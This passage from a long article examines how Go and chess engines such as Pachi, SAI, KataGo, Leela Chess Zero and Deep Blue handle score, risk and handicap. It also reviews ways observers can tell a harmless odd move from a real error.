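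Dynamic komi helped more in handicap games, which Baudiš tested with one to six stones. When Pachi took Black against GNU Go at level 10, dynamic komi clearly improved its results. When Pachi took White and gave stones to GNU Go at level 1, the win-rate-based version helped but the linear version didn't. Pachi still made worse use of its handicap stones against GNU Go at level 10 than GNU Go at level 1 did, though Baudiš warned that games between two levels of one program may be misleading.

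By November 2011, Pachi's developers had replaced the win-rate-based version. Baudiš and Gailly (2011) reported in *Pachi* that it had "scaling problems" and asked other researchers to avoid self-play experiments. The new version started from the linear formula but tried to keep the win rate between 0.80 and 0.85. They described it as great in handicap games but "point-hungry in endgame", the opposite of the earlier version's strange endgame habit.

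### How false points can lose a real game

False komi can make an engine take risks it doesn't need. In the earlier example, an engine was right to defend a weak group and win by 4.5 points for certain, because playing elsewhere to keep an 8.5-point lead carried a 5% risk of losing.

If the search gives the opponent six false points, defending loses by 1.5 points in the search, while playing elsewhere wins by 2.5 points 95% of the time. The engine therefore leaves the group undefended and loses one in 20 real games that it could have won for certain.

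False komi can make an engine too cautious when it is behind. If the engine is 20 points behind and the search gives it 20 false points, it may choose solid moves that keep the deficit at 20. These moves do well in the search but lose the real game. A gamble that works one time in five might have saved it. Playing solidly makes sense only if the opponent is likely to give back the 20 points later.

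Baudiš limited this problem in two ways. Pachi never received more than 30 false points, because with 100 the search "completely loses touch with reality". It also received none once about 95% of the game was over, so that it could resign if it was too far behind to catch up.

### Learning the whole curve

Pachi had to search for a false komi that made the game look even. SAI can calculate it directly, because Morandin and colleagues trained its network to predict two numbers instead of a single win probability. These are the expected lead on the board and the firmness β, which together determine the S-shaped curve described earlier. With L again the expected lead including komi, and x a number of bonus points for the engine, the curve becomes

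win probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(L + x)))

A negative x is a handicap. The network learns from wins and losses alone, so it has to be trained on similar positions at many different scores. The team therefore started a third of the training games from the middle of other games, with a new komi that made the position even. In earlier experiments on a 7-by-7 board, the network did not learn both numbers correctly without these restarts.

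Two settings between 0 and 1, λ and μ, determine how SAI uses the curve. SAI starts from its real win probability p in the current position and calculates a target for each setting. For λ the target is

(1 − λ)p + 0.5λ

and the formula for μ is the same. SAI then finds the number of bonus points at which the current position would have each target as its win probability. During the search, it rates every position by its average win probability over all the values of x between those two numbers. With both settings at 0, it plays only to win. With both at 1, it plays as if the game were always even. With λ at 1 and μ at 0, it averages over everything from the real score to an even game.

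Suppose SAI leads by 10 points, β is 0.5, and one move keeps the whole lead while another reduces it to 8. The formula gives these ratings:

| λ | μ | Move that keeps 10 points | Move that keeps 8 points | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 0 | 86.3% | 74.1% | 12.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 50.0% | 26.9% | 23.1 |

The higher settings make the two-point difference much easier to detect. The middle setting still gives some weight to the real score, but with the last one the engine would give up a safe win for a chance at more points.

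Morandin and colleagues also tried switching the special settings on only when SAI's win probability was above 50%, because SAI would otherwise overestimate its chances when it was behind. The table shows results for this version playing White on a 9-by-9 board, averaged over three strong networks. The margins are for won games only.

| λ | μ | Wins against an equal | Average margin | Wins against a weaker network | Average margin |
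|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1 | 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

Against the weaker network, the mildest setting gained about ten points per win with no measurable drop in win rate. Against an equally strong opponent, the same setting lowered the win rate by five percentage points, a statistically significant loss. The strongest setting in the table lowered it by almost 17. When a risk goes wrong, the engine has time to recover against a weaker opponent but often not against an equal one.

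The fall was smaller when SAI played Black against an equal opponent. It won 30.0% of games normally and 31.7% on the mildest setting, and its average margin rose from 11.2 to 14.6 points. White has a slight advantage on this board with a komi of 7.5, so Black wins less often and has a comfortable lead less often. The special settings therefore have fewer chances to do harm.

### Recoveries and slack moves

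The same method can help an engine that is far behind. If SAI rates a lost position as closer than it is, it may, like a patient human player in a handicap game, keep playing solid moves until a weaker opponent makes a mistake.

Morandin and colleagues tested this by having SAI play White against the weaker network, which received two stones. SAI's komi of 6.5 offset only part of that handicap. On the normal setting, two of the three strong networks won less than 5% of these games. With λ at 0.5, one of them won 12.0% and the other 22.5%. The third network, which had done better on the normal setting, did not improve noticeably.

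Setting λ to 1 brought no further gains. When SAI was less far behind, setting λ to 0.5 helped only in some cases. A moderate false bonus can therefore help SAI win some nearly hopeless games, but it isn't a reliable way to play from behind. The team suggested returning to the real win probability as soon as the opponent makes a mistake that gives SAI a real chance again.

The team tested whether SAI's endgames also looked better to humans by comparing them with those of Leela Zero, which plays only to win. The two strong amateurs found inferior moves by the winner in nine of Leela Zero's 20 games. They also reviewed 20 games that SAI, with λ at 1 and μ at 0, won against the same weak network, and found inferior moves in only two. SAI's average margin was 16.0 points, compared with 6.3 for Leela Zero.

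But Leela Zero won 359 of 400 direct games against SAI on that setting, so ranking the two engines by how tidy their endgames looked would put the weaker one first.

The comparison doesn't isolate the objective, because the two engines also had different networks and training. SAI's games against humans help to fill this gap. The team set λ and μ to 0 for these games, since its main goal was to win. SAI beat Oh Chimin, a Korean amateur of roughly professional strength, by 2.5 points in their first game, and its own evaluations suggest that it made slack moves from move 20 onwards. So the network that produced tidy endgames on one setting also made slack moves when it was playing only to win.

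### KataGo's bounded score term

KataGo limits how much its reward for score can ever count. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, gives a won game +1 and a lost game −1, and then adds

c · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

Here x is the final score margin, b is the width of the board, and c sets the weight of the score. Wu used 0.5 for c during the first two days of training and 0.4 after that. The arctangent rises steeply in the middle and flattens at both ends, so the term stays between −c and +c.

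At the start of each search, KataGo centres the curve at x₀, the final margin that its network predicts. If the curve were always centred at zero, an engine that led by 40 points would be on a flat part, where one more point would be worth less than a fifth as much as in an even game. Moving the curve keeps small gains worthwhile whatever the score.

With c at 0.4 on a full-size board, two extra points near x₀ add about 0.027 to the reward, the same as a rise of 1.3 percentage points in win probability. A gain of 100 points adds less than a rise of 18 percentage points in win probability. In the earlier choice between a quiet move and a wild one, the quiet move is still far ahead, at about 0.80 to −0.60.

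The same formula shows how much risk KataGo will take for points. In the weak-group example, it still defends when the chance of losing the game is 5%. But with x₀ at 8, it would leave the group alone and keep the four points if that chance were below about 2.4%. An engine that plays only to win would defend at any risk above zero. KataGo's score term therefore removes some slack moves but adds a small, deliberate risk, in addition to any danger its network does not detect.

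According to KataGo's project page, the score term is meant to strengthen play in handicap games when the engine is far behind and to reduce slack play in the endgame when it is winning. The 2024 version of its sample configuration file, *gtp_example.cfg*, splits the term into a static part with a weight of 0.10 and a dynamic part, which follows the expected score, with a weight of 0.30. The two weights add up to Wu's later value of 0.4.

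The file also moves the middle of the dynamic part 20% of the way back towards zero, up to a limit. If KataGo leads by 20 points, the middle is at 16 instead of 20. Losing ten points then lowers the value KataGo maximises by more than gaining ten would raise it, which favours safe play. If KataGo is 20 points behind, the effect reverses and favours a gamble. A human would also play more safely when ahead and take more risks when behind.

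KataGo has other default settings that deal with strange moves more directly. One gives it a slight incentive to finish games as humans do, without wasting moves in its own territory. Another removes moves that only prolong a lost game. These settings make KataGo's play look more sensible without improving its judgement of the position.

By default, KataGo shortens its search when its win probability is above 95%, so that human opponents don't have to wait. This could make its play look less sensible, because it leaves less search to correct an error just when a slack move is most likely. According to the file, the setting should be off for matches that compare engines at a fixed amount of computing per move.

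### Training for a weaker opponent

A score term rewards a losing engine for losing by less, but it contains no information about which positions a weaker opponent will find hard. KataGo can learn this from unequal games. *KataGo new run* (lightvector, 2020) describes adding a small number of training games in which one side searches much more than the other but starts at a disadvantage, either from handicap stones or from an unfavourable komi.

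An extra input tells the network whether it is playing the side with more search or the side with less. The network learns that the side with more search wins more often than the position alone would suggest, especially when the position is messy, so it learns to complicate the game as the stronger side and play solidly as the weaker one. Both sides always try to win, so the stronger side learns to set problems for an opponent that is trying to avoid them.

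In a real handicap game, KataGo sets the extra input to "stronger" for its own moves and "weaker" for its opponent's, without reducing either side's search. It then predicts the win probability as if a strong player and a weaker one were playing out the rest of the game, instead of two equals. This comes closer to the practical standard of error.

After the change, KataGo stopped opening with invasions of all four corners in games with large handicaps, although it still tended to play them in even games. lightvector suspected that the invasions settled the position too early and made the game too easy for the weaker side. Other forum members praised the new style, but they were judging from a few example games. According to the sample configuration file, the method greatly improves KataGo's strength in handicap games.

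The file gives the assumed advantage in doublings of search, from −3 to 3, so a setting of 3 represents eight times the opponent's search. By default, KataGo adjusts the advantage to the handicap, with a cap of 0.045 doublings for each point of the opponent's lead. If KataGo started 18 points behind, as in its match against Shin Jinseo, the cap would be about 0.8 doublings, or 1.75 times the opponent's search.

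This method has two main limits. The weaker side in training is still KataGo, which lightvector rates well above a strong amateur even with a small search. It makes fewer mistakes than most humans, and not necessarily the same ones. The adjusted ratings are also misleading for reviewing a game, because they favour the side labelled "stronger". One player on the forum decided to keep reviewing handicap games with the normal version for this reason. KataGo's default adjustment for handicap games doesn't affect its analysis tools.

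### Chess engines that start a piece down

Chess has a similar tradition of playing at odds, in which the stronger player starts without one or more pieces. A normal engine is poorly suited to this because it picks moves as if the opponent will reply well. Developers of Leela Chess Zero have therefore built versions for different odds, and these play on the website Lichess.

An early test came in March 2024, when Leela played the grandmaster David Navara without one of its knights. Sadler (2024), in *GM David Navara*, describes the match as a product of Leela's contempt feature, a setting that makes an engine play as if its opponent were weaker and so avoid simplifying into positions that are easy to play. The developers later trained networks specifically for odds games like this one.

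In 2025 Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, played three matches against these engines. Kaufman, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, gives the results:

| Piece missing from Leela's side | Type of game | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | Bullet | Drawn match |
| Knight | Blitz | Leela won 14–2 |
| Rook | Blitz | Leela won 9.5–4.5 |

Blitz games last a few minutes, and bullet games are even shorter. In the rook match, Nakamura moved first in eight of the 14 games. Leela won seven games, lost two and drew five. Early in 2024, *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* had estimated that the rook-odds version would play like someone rated between 2300 and 2500 by FIDE, the international chess federation. Nakamura is far stronger than that, so the engine had probably improved a great deal, although the estimate was for slower games.

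These results are the clearest evidence that an engine can play well from a position it should lose. An extra rook is normally a winning advantage for a strong player. But the matches don't show how much each change contributed. According to Kaufman, better hardware helped in the rook match. Short time limits also make mistakes more likely.

Slower games give the human more time to find the right replies. At an event in Jerusalem in December 2025, Leela beat a top international master, the title below grandmaster, at knight odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) later estimated that a player needs a FIDE rating of about 2600, the level of a strong grandmaster, to break even at those odds in classical chess. For odds of two knights, it estimated a break-even rating closer to 2000 for established adult players.

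The post also estimates the value of each handicap at the start of the game. If a missing f-pawn counts as 1, a knight is worth about 3, a bishop 3.5, a rook 4 and a queen 8. Chess books usually value a rook at 5 and a queen at 9, but the post argues that those figures apply to endings. A rook does little at the start of a game, so Leela has time to create problems before the opponent's extra rook becomes active. This may help explain why Nakamura, who had expected the larger handicap to matter more, still lost at rook odds.

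In 2026 the developers offered a public test at larger odds. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first titled player with a Lichess blitz rating above 2500 to make a plus score (more wins than losses) over 30 consecutive games. Leela played without its queen, and its opponent played without one knight. That challenge had ended by 20 March, when another began at odds of two knights. A single plus score would not have shown that the human was the better player at those odds. If there were no draws, a player with an exactly even chance in each game would make a plus score in a given set of 30 about 43% of the time.

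## Which tests separate a harmless oddity from a real error?

Changing the objective can make an engine's play tidier, but an observer usually has to judge the engine as it is. The tests below run from strongest to weakest. The strongest give a position's true value but cover few positions. The weaker ones work almost anywhere, but they rely on an engine's own evaluations, which may contain the error the observer is looking for.

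### Looking up the answer

When few pieces remain on a chessboard, looking up the position before and after a move in a tablebase shows whether the move worsened the result under perfect play. According to revoof, Lichess offers this lookup free on its analysis board for up to seven pieces. If an engine has found a forced mate, that is equally good evidence, because its search has refuted every defence.

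Researchers at the University of Alberta used the same test to measure how often engines make real errors. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, gave Leela Chess Zero every three- and four-piece position, apart from trivial endings, in which the choice of move could change the result. A slow win counted as correct. They compared a barely trained network, rated 1717, with a strong one rated 3062. These are the totals for the six four-piece endings, about 20.6 million positions:

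| Network | Search | Mistakes | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | None | 2,061,880 | 10% |
| Weak | 400 simulations | 171,936 | 0.83% |
| Strong | None | 47,581 | 0.23% |
| Strong | 400 simulations | 714 | 0.0035% |

With a small search, the strong network made one mistake in about 29,000 positions, and none in positions with three pieces. So an odd move by a strong engine in such a simple ending is very probably harmless. But that rate is an average over every legal position, including many that would never arise in a game, and the remaining errors cluster in long endings. Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that even a small search removed all errors when the critical mate was less than 35 half-moves away.

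*Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?* (Sadmine, Husna and Müller, 2023) added Stockfish and a sample of five-piece endings. Without search, Stockfish made a mistake in 1.47% of won positions and 1.67% of drawn ones. Leela's rates were 1.32% and 1.07%. These figures overstate how often the engines would go wrong in a real game, where they search. When the researchers retested four sets of positions, searching just 400 positions per move removed most of the mistakes.

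The networks made errors even with a huge material advantage. With a queen and a rook against a single pawn, Leela's network spoiled 1.14% of its wins and Stockfish's spoiled 0.26%. In 87% of Stockfish's errors in this endgame, White was attacking the pawn, which a human would normally capture.

Both studies left out positions that were already lost. Sadmine and colleagues call them "of no use in identifying mistakes", which is correct by the true-value standard. Because of this omission, the strongest test does not measure how well an engine plays when it is losing.

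### Solving a Go endgame

Go has no equivalent of a tablebase, because the board fills up and the positions don't become simpler. But a program can solve some endgames exactly. If safe stones divide the unsettled parts of the board into separate areas, it can analyse each area on its own and combine the results.

In *Analysing KataGo*, Husna and Müller (2025) used such a solver to test KataGo on endgames that White can win by half a point. At that margin, losing a single point loses the game. When KataGo played White against the solver from positions in perfectly played games, it kept the win 90.8% of the time.

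The solver can also separate slack moves from errors. For each position, Husna and Müller checked whether KataGo's move kept the best possible result. They also checked whether it was the largest move on the board, one that gains at least as much as any alternative whatever the other areas look like. These are the results for the strong network with a search of 100 simulations:

| Source of positions | Positions | Kept the best result | Was also the largest move |
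|---|---|---|---|
| Perfectly played games | 125 | 97.6% | 85.0% |
| Simplified versions of one problem | 345 | 100% | 73.8% |

In the simplified positions, KataGo never made a real error, but more than a quarter of its moves were worth less than the best move available. AlphaGo also made such a move in its fifth game against Lee Sedol, when it took 1 point instead of 1.25.

An exact check can also show that strong programs are weaker than people thought. Husna and Müller cite the board game awari, which Romein and Bal solved completely. Two top programs that had seemed almost perfect chose a correct move only 82% and 87% of the time.

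### Searching for longer

When no exact answer is available, the observer can let an engine search for longer. This usually helps, but a moderately longer search can give a worse answer than a short one. In one ending that Haque and colleagues studied, a pawn move wins and a king move only draws. Leela's network favored the pawn move without any search, but searches of up to 1,600 simulations chose the king move, so an observer who stopped there would have mistaken the winning move for an error. The search found the win after about 2,200 simulations and settled on the pawn move from 2,700.

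In Go, Husna and Müller found that KataGo's strong network solved more of the endgame problems as the search grew, but then solved fewer. In one problem, it found a winning move after 1,600 simulations and later dropped it for a losing one. In another, which has only one winning move, KataGo had still not chosen that move after 200,000 simulations and kept switching between three losing moves.

An observer can use the ratings to spot a failed search. In that last problem, KataGo gave White a win probability of 30 to 34%, although the position is a win for White. With perfect ratings, every winning move would be at 100% and every losing move at 0%. If the candidate moves in a late endgame all have similar ratings in between, the engine hasn't resolved the position. Clear ratings can also be wrong. Stockfish searched 11 billion positions and still rated a fortress as a win.

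The engine's move and the alternative also need equally deep searches. Guid and Bratko note in *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* that ratings of won positions tend to rise as the search deepens. If the observer searches the engine's move briefly and the alternative for an hour, the alternative may look better only because its search was deeper.

### Asking a different engine

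A second engine can catch an error that the first engine repeats however long it searches. But engines' evaluations also differ when neither engine has made a serious mistake. Guid and Bratko show a position from a 1914 game that ten engine versions, all searching to the same depth, rated anywhere from +0.20 to −0.35 pawns. Two successive versions of one engine differed by 0.35 pawns. These programs are much weaker than current ones, but the example shows why a difference of a third of a pawn between two engines is poor evidence of a mistake.

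Engine evaluations are more reliable when averaged over many moves than when used to judge a single one. When Guid and Bratko used different engines to rank world chess champions by the quality of their moves, players whose scores clearly differed stayed in the same order. A systematic difference between engines largely cancels out when it affects every player, but it can determine whether a single move counts as an error.

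The second engine should also have different blind spots from the first. KataGo and the transformer engine both misjudged rings of stones, so their agreement that a ring was safe would have been weak evidence. Stockfish and Leela are better for checking each other because they use different kinds of search and network.

### Playing the position out

The observer can also play many games from the position after the odd move, play the same number after the best alternative, and compare the results. With 400 games for each move, the typical random error in the difference is about 3.5 percentage points if the position is even, and 0.7 points if one side wins 99% of the time. The test can therefore detect large errors but not small ones.

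The results depend on who plays the games. Morandin and colleagues had strong versions of their Go engine SAI play with a six-point handicap. These versions won 6% of games against themselves, 8% against a slightly weaker network, and 51% and 64% against two much weaker ones. So a move that gives up six points may lose almost every game against an equal opponent but still leave good chances against a weak one.

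Games played from a position also don't always reveal its true value. Fernando and Müller point out in *Analyzing Simulations in Monte Carlo Tree Search for the Game of Go* that a game ends with the correct winner only if the number of result-changing mistakes is even, so that they cancel out. In simulated games by the Go engine Fuego, both sides sometimes missed the same vital move for many turns. Each miss changed who should win, so the winner depended on how many other moves happened to be available. Strong engines make far fewer mistakes, but two copies of the same engine can still overlook the same moves.

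Playing out a position can prove that an engine makes real errors without showing where. Haque, Husna and colleagues argue that if Black wins some of an engine's games against itself and White wins others, the engine must be making errors, because the starting position has only one result under perfect play.

### Comparing points with win probability

An easier test uses two numbers that many engines report, the score and the win probability. By the engine's own estimate, a Go move that loses two points is harmless if the win probability barely falls, but an error if it falls by ten percentage points.

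Chess websites do something similar when they review human games. Lichess converts Stockfish's ratings to win percentages with the formula given earlier, and scores each move from 0 to 100 by how much it lowers that percentage. If d is the fall in percentage points, the move's accuracy is

103.17 · e^(−0.04354d) − 3.17

Two moves that each lose four pawns get very different scores:

| Change in Stockfish's rating | Win percentage before | Win percentage after | Fall (percentage points) | Accuracy |
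|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 to +6 | 97.5% | 90.1% | 7.4 | 71% |
| +0.5 to −3.5 | 54.6% | 21.6% | 33.0 | 21% |

Lichess based its curve on games between players rated 2300, so the curve underestimates the chances of an engine that is ahead. The forum post *Which centipawn calculation algorithm is Lichess currently using?* contrasts it with Stockfish's documentation, where a one-pawn lead means a 50% chance of a win and almost no chance of a loss. That gives an average result of about 75%, compared with 59% on the Lichess curve. Between strong engines, even a three-pawn lead usually wins, so the fall from +10 to +6 would lower the engine's average result by much less than seven percentage points.

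The measure can be too lenient for a human. *Calculating accuracy* (Ferdy, 2023) replies to a complaint that a player can blunder a piece in a winning position and still score 100%, even if only a computer could win from there. It suggests dividing the lost winning chances by the chances the player had. A fall from 98% to 96% is then an error of about 2%, and a fall from 4% to 2% is an error of 50%. This makes the losing side's errors visible but also magnifies the noise in an engine's ratings near zero.

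The comparison fails if the engine's evaluation of the position is wrong, as KataGo's was when it left its ring of stones undefended with an estimated win probability above 99%.

### How studies of human play treat lopsided positions

Researchers who use engines to grade human players have to decide how to treat positions that are already won or lost. In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, Guid and Bratko compared 14 world champions by how far their moves fell short of the engine Crafty's choices. They left out a move if Crafty rated both it and the best alternative beyond two pawns in either direction, so a move that lowered the evaluation from +5 to +3 didn't count, but one that lowered it from +3 to +1 did.

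The reasons for leaving out moves played when the result seems settled match the practical standard of error, since a winning player may prefer a safer move and a losing player may prefer one that sets a fallible opponent more problems. Counting such moves as errors would penalise good decisions, but leaving out these positions also hides the bad decisions made in them.

Regan and Haworth (2011), in *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, kept more of these moves but gave them less weight. From over 150,000 games, they found that players' measured errors grew steadily as the position became less balanced. They therefore divided each small loss by 1 + x, where x is the size of the advantage in pawns for either side. A fall from an even position to x pawns behind then costs

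ln(1 + x)

Under Regan and Haworth's formula, losing one pawn counts as 0.69 from an even position, 0.41 from two pawns ahead and 0.29 from two pawns behind. They still left out positions with an advantage of more than three pawns. If the formula held beyond that limit, a fall from +0.5 to −3.5 would count about 4.2 times as much as a fall from +10 to +6. On the Lichess curve, the ratio is 4.4.

Players may make larger errors in lopsided positions because they take sensible risks there, or because they notice small differences less. Regan, Biswas and Zhou tested these explanations in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess* (2014), using more than 700,000 positions from human games. A 150-point rating difference between opponents changes a player's chances by about as much as a pawn. If players were adjusting their risks to their chances, the position where they make the smallest errors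 should also shift by about a pawn when they face such an opponent. Their errors were still smallest in even positions, which counts against calculated risk as the main explanation.

For engines, by contrast, the average error hardly grew with the size of their lead, though it did grow when they were behind. The engines tested are now more than ten years old, but the result suggests that when a chess engine is ahead, a sharp fall in the evaluation of its position is unusual and worth checking. An engine that shuffles its pieces can waste thirty moves without any such fall, so this kind of measure will miss it.

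### Shifting the komi

In Go, an observer can test whether an engine gave up points only because it didn't need them. The observer changes the komi until the engine rates the game as close, then lets it choose again from the same position. If it now takes the points, it could tell the moves apart and gave up the points earlier because it didn't need them. If it repeats the odd move, either the move is better than it looks or the engine has misjudged it. Spight expected AlphaGo to take the points if its 1-point endgame move were tested this way.

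Fernando and Müller used a similar method to measure each move's value in points. For positions from games on a 9-by-9 board, they used Fuego to find the komi at which Black's win probability would be 50%. They repeated this after each legal move and took the change in komi as the move's value.

Repeating the procedure could change a value by a few points, so Fernando and Müller counted a move as a blunder only if it changed the winner and lost at least five points. Fuego's own choice was a blunder by this measure in 242 of 56,968 positions, or 0.4%. The method would be too noisy to measure the loss from most two-point slack moves. SAI's network would not need the repeated searches.

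Changing the komi shows what the engine would play in a close game, but that move may be wrong in the real game. In the earlier weak-group example, the false points made the engine leave the group undefended, so this test would wrongly class the sound defence as a slack move.

### A slow mate and a queen sacrifice

Two chess moves discussed earlier show how the tests work together. Ruoss and colleagues' searchless program played a knight check that forces mate in five instead of three, and a losing engine sacrificed its queen to delay a mate in three by one move. Chess has no komi to shift, but the observer can change the objective in another way and see whether the engine still makes the same choice.

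| Test | Slow mate | Queen sacrifice |
|---|---|---|
| Exact result | Won before and after | Lost before and after |
| Longer search or second engine | Still a forced mate | Still a forced mate |
| Games against a strong engine | Nearly all won with either move | All lost with either move |
| Loss of win probability | None | None |
| Changed objective | Chooses the faster mate if speed counts | Keeps the queen if material counts |

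Both moves pass, but the result means more for the slow mate, where the only danger is that the program makes a mistake before it finishes. With the earlier 0.1% chance of a mistake per move, the slower mate lowers the program's chance of winning by 0.2 percentage points. The observer would need about 8,000 games with each move to detect that difference, but could measure it without knowing anything about the opponent.

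For the queen sacrifice, the tests assume an opponent who always finds the mate. Suppose instead that in 20% of games a human opponent misses the mate in three, and that the engine saves half of those games if it still has its queen. Keeping the queen then saves 10% of games. If the engine saves only 1% of games after the sacrifice, the sacrifice reduces its chance of saving the game by nine-tenths, and none of the five tests detects this.

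To detect such an error, the observer needs to estimate how likely the opponent is to choose each reply. Regan and Haworth built a model that does this for players of a given strength. Let δ be the rescaled loss from a reply compared with the best one. The model gives the reply a weight of

y = e^(−(δ/s)^c)

where s measures how well the player notices small differences (lower is better) and c how consistently the player avoids bad moves. If p₀ is the probability of the best reply, the probability of any other reply is p₀ raised to the power 1/y, and p₀ is set so that the probabilities add up to one.

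If the opponent has two replies, one that keeps a two-pawn lead and one that makes the game even, the model with c at 0.5 predicts that the opponent will choose the wrong one about 5% of the time when s is 0.07 and 14% when s is 0.16. Both values of s are within the range that Regan and Haworth found for human players.

This model is still too crude for judging most desperate moves. It was fitted without positions in which either side led by more than three pawns. It also uses only the final ratings of the replies, so an obvious threat and a deep trap look the same in it if the wrong reply is worse by the same amount in both.

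Guid and Bratko's measure of complexity could help assess the traps. They had Crafty search each position to depths from 2 to 12 half-moves. Whenever the best move changed, they added the difference in evaluation between the best and second-best moves. If a threat has an obvious answer, that answer is best at every depth, so the complexity is zero. If a tempting capture looks best until depth 7 and a quiet reply is two pawns better at depth 8, the complexity is 2. The world champions made larger errors in more complex positions, so a losing move that leads to such a position is a better practical try.

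A position that is hard for most players may be easy for a particular one. Shin Jinseo knew by heart the corner sequence that KataGo chose against him, so a general measure of difficulty would have overrated it. Games against KataGo would have made Lee Sedol's wedge against AlphaGo look hopeless, and only a model of AlphaGo's own weaknesses could have shown how good a try it was.

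## What can a weaker observer conclude without a stronger engine to check?

Most of the tests so far use exact answers or an engine at least as strong as the one under review. A spectator at a match usually has only the moves and perhaps some numbers from the engine's screen. When a much stronger player makes a move that looks bad, the spectator has to decide whether to doubt the player's judgement or their own.

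### The case for deferring to the engine

One answer is that human observers should always doubt their own judgment. Yudkowsky (2016) defended this view in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins* while AlphaGo was winning its third game against Lee Sedol. He argued that if a human thinks move X is best and a much stronger player chooses Y, the human should conclude that X is worse than it looked or that Y is better than it looked.

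Yudkowsky, who works on the risks of AI, compares AlphaGo's moves to share prices. The price of a widely traded share may turn out to be wrong, but an ordinary investor can't predict which way it will move. Similarly, he argues, AlphaGo may fall short of perfect play, but no human can identify where. He calls this property instrumental efficiency. By his test, anyone who can predict a systematic difference between the engine's moves and the moves that lead to a win has found an inefficiency.

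The argument could also explain why the first two games had looked close to professionals, who thought Lee was doing well until late in each. Yudkowsky suspected that Lee's chances had been shrinking all along, and that the professionals missed this because they were looking for a visible lead in territory, which AlphaGo had no reason to build.

AlphaGo then lost the fourth game with a run of moves that even weak players could see were bad. Yudkowsky added a note that the loss had at least partly invalidated the argument. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for humans to follow but a few were just stupid. He thought even the close-looking games might have been a quirk of Monte Carlo search. He called the stage at which an engine outplays humans in most respects but still has flaws that a human can learn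 to exploit the "Kasparov Window", and thought it might be wider than expected. He believed chess engines had left that stage years earlier, so the original argument still fully applied to them.

For Go, the revised version has held up better than the original. Engines became far stronger than any human, but KataGo still lost rings of stones while rating its position as won, and Kellin Pelrine learned to exploit this without computer help. That is an inefficiency by Yudkowsky's own test. KataGo also makes the kind of errors the original argument allows for. It failed to win about 9% of the won endgames it played against an exact solver, and few human spectators could have identified the mistakes. Deferring to the engine is therefore still a good default in an ordinary game of Go, but not when the position involves one of the engine's known weaknesses.

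The argument is stronger for chess, though a good player can sometimes recognise a fortress that the engine misjudges. Lost positions are a more common exception. When an engine gives up its queen to delay mate by one move, a club player may well be right to prefer keeping the queen.

The argument also covers only the chance of winning, so it doesn't apply to a complaint that a move cost points.

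### Deep Blue's rook move

In May 1997 the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, played six games in New York against IBM's chess computer, Deep Blue. Kasparov won the first. Near the end of that game he had two pawns close to promotion, and Deep Blue could have given check by moving a rook to f5. It moved the rook to d1 instead. Kasparov pushed a pawn to g7, one square from promotion, and Deep Blue's team resigned.

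Members of the team have said that the move came from a bug. In *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, a radio story by Foo (2014), the engineer Murray Campbell says that Deep Blue had been calculating a move that would prolong the game, then switched at the last second and played a random one. In *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, the chess programmer Robert Hyatt at first doubted this, but accepted it when another forum member quoted a book by Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's designers. According to the quoted passages, the same bug had made a smaller version of the program throw away a pawn in a training game. The bug involved how the program managed its time, and Hsu's colleague Joe Hoane fixed it that night.

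The rook move probably didn't change the result. Campbell thought Deep Blue was going to lose anyway. Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*, reproduces grandmaster John Nunn's analysis of the rook check. Kasparov would have had to choose the right square for his king, after which the main line gives him a new queen. The rook move was therefore an error by the practical standard, since it ended a game in which Kasparov could still have gone wrong, but not by the true-value standard. Deep Blue made a more serious error earlier. Schaeffer and Plaat (1997), in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, report that it could have drawn after the exchange of queens if it had searched a little deeper. Their account of the game doesn't mention the rook move.

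How the move affected Kasparov is disputed. The statistician Nate Silver wrote in a 2012 book that it shook Kasparov's confidence. Boyd recounts in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?* that Kasparov spent the evening on the move and decided that it showed how deeply Deep Blue was calculating. Campbell had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up analysing it. He suggests that Kasparov then overestimated the machine in the second game, but calls this only a theory.

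Kasparov denies it, and his aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov considered the idea ridiculous. *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking* (Collins, 2017) summarises Kasparov's own book, in which he says he dismissed the move as the kind of inexplicable thing computers do when they are lost. If so, he was largely right, since the position was lost and the move had no deeper purpose.

Both versions come from people with a stake in the story, and Campbell's account of that night is hearsay. Schaeffer and Plaat, writing soon after the match, describe Kasparov as exuberant after the first game and say that Deep Blue had played just as he expected. That supports the denial, but it doesn't cover what he concluded later that night. Friedel, who was on Kasparov's team and might have settled the question, left readers to judge for themselves when he introduced a documentary that repeated the claim.

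The second game is much better evidence that Kasparov trusted the machine too much. He had offered Deep Blue the chance to win material, which he expected any computer to take. It played a quiet bishop move instead, and he later suggested that a human had intervened. Near the end, Deep Blue moved its king to the wrong square. Kasparov resigned, although analysis at the time found that he could have forced a draw by checking the king indefinitely. According to Greengard, Kasparov would have tried this against a human but assumed that the computer would never allow such a draw. Schaeffer and Plaat explain that the draw was too deep for Deep Blue's search.

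Kasparov had in effect applied Yudkowsky's rule to an engine that wasn't strong enough for it, and by that analysis it lost him half a point. He could have tested the rule by playing on, without risking a worse result. Science Friday's *How Did A Computer Beat A Chess Grandmaster?* quotes him later admitting that he worried so much about what Deep Blue could do that he overlooked how badly he was playing.

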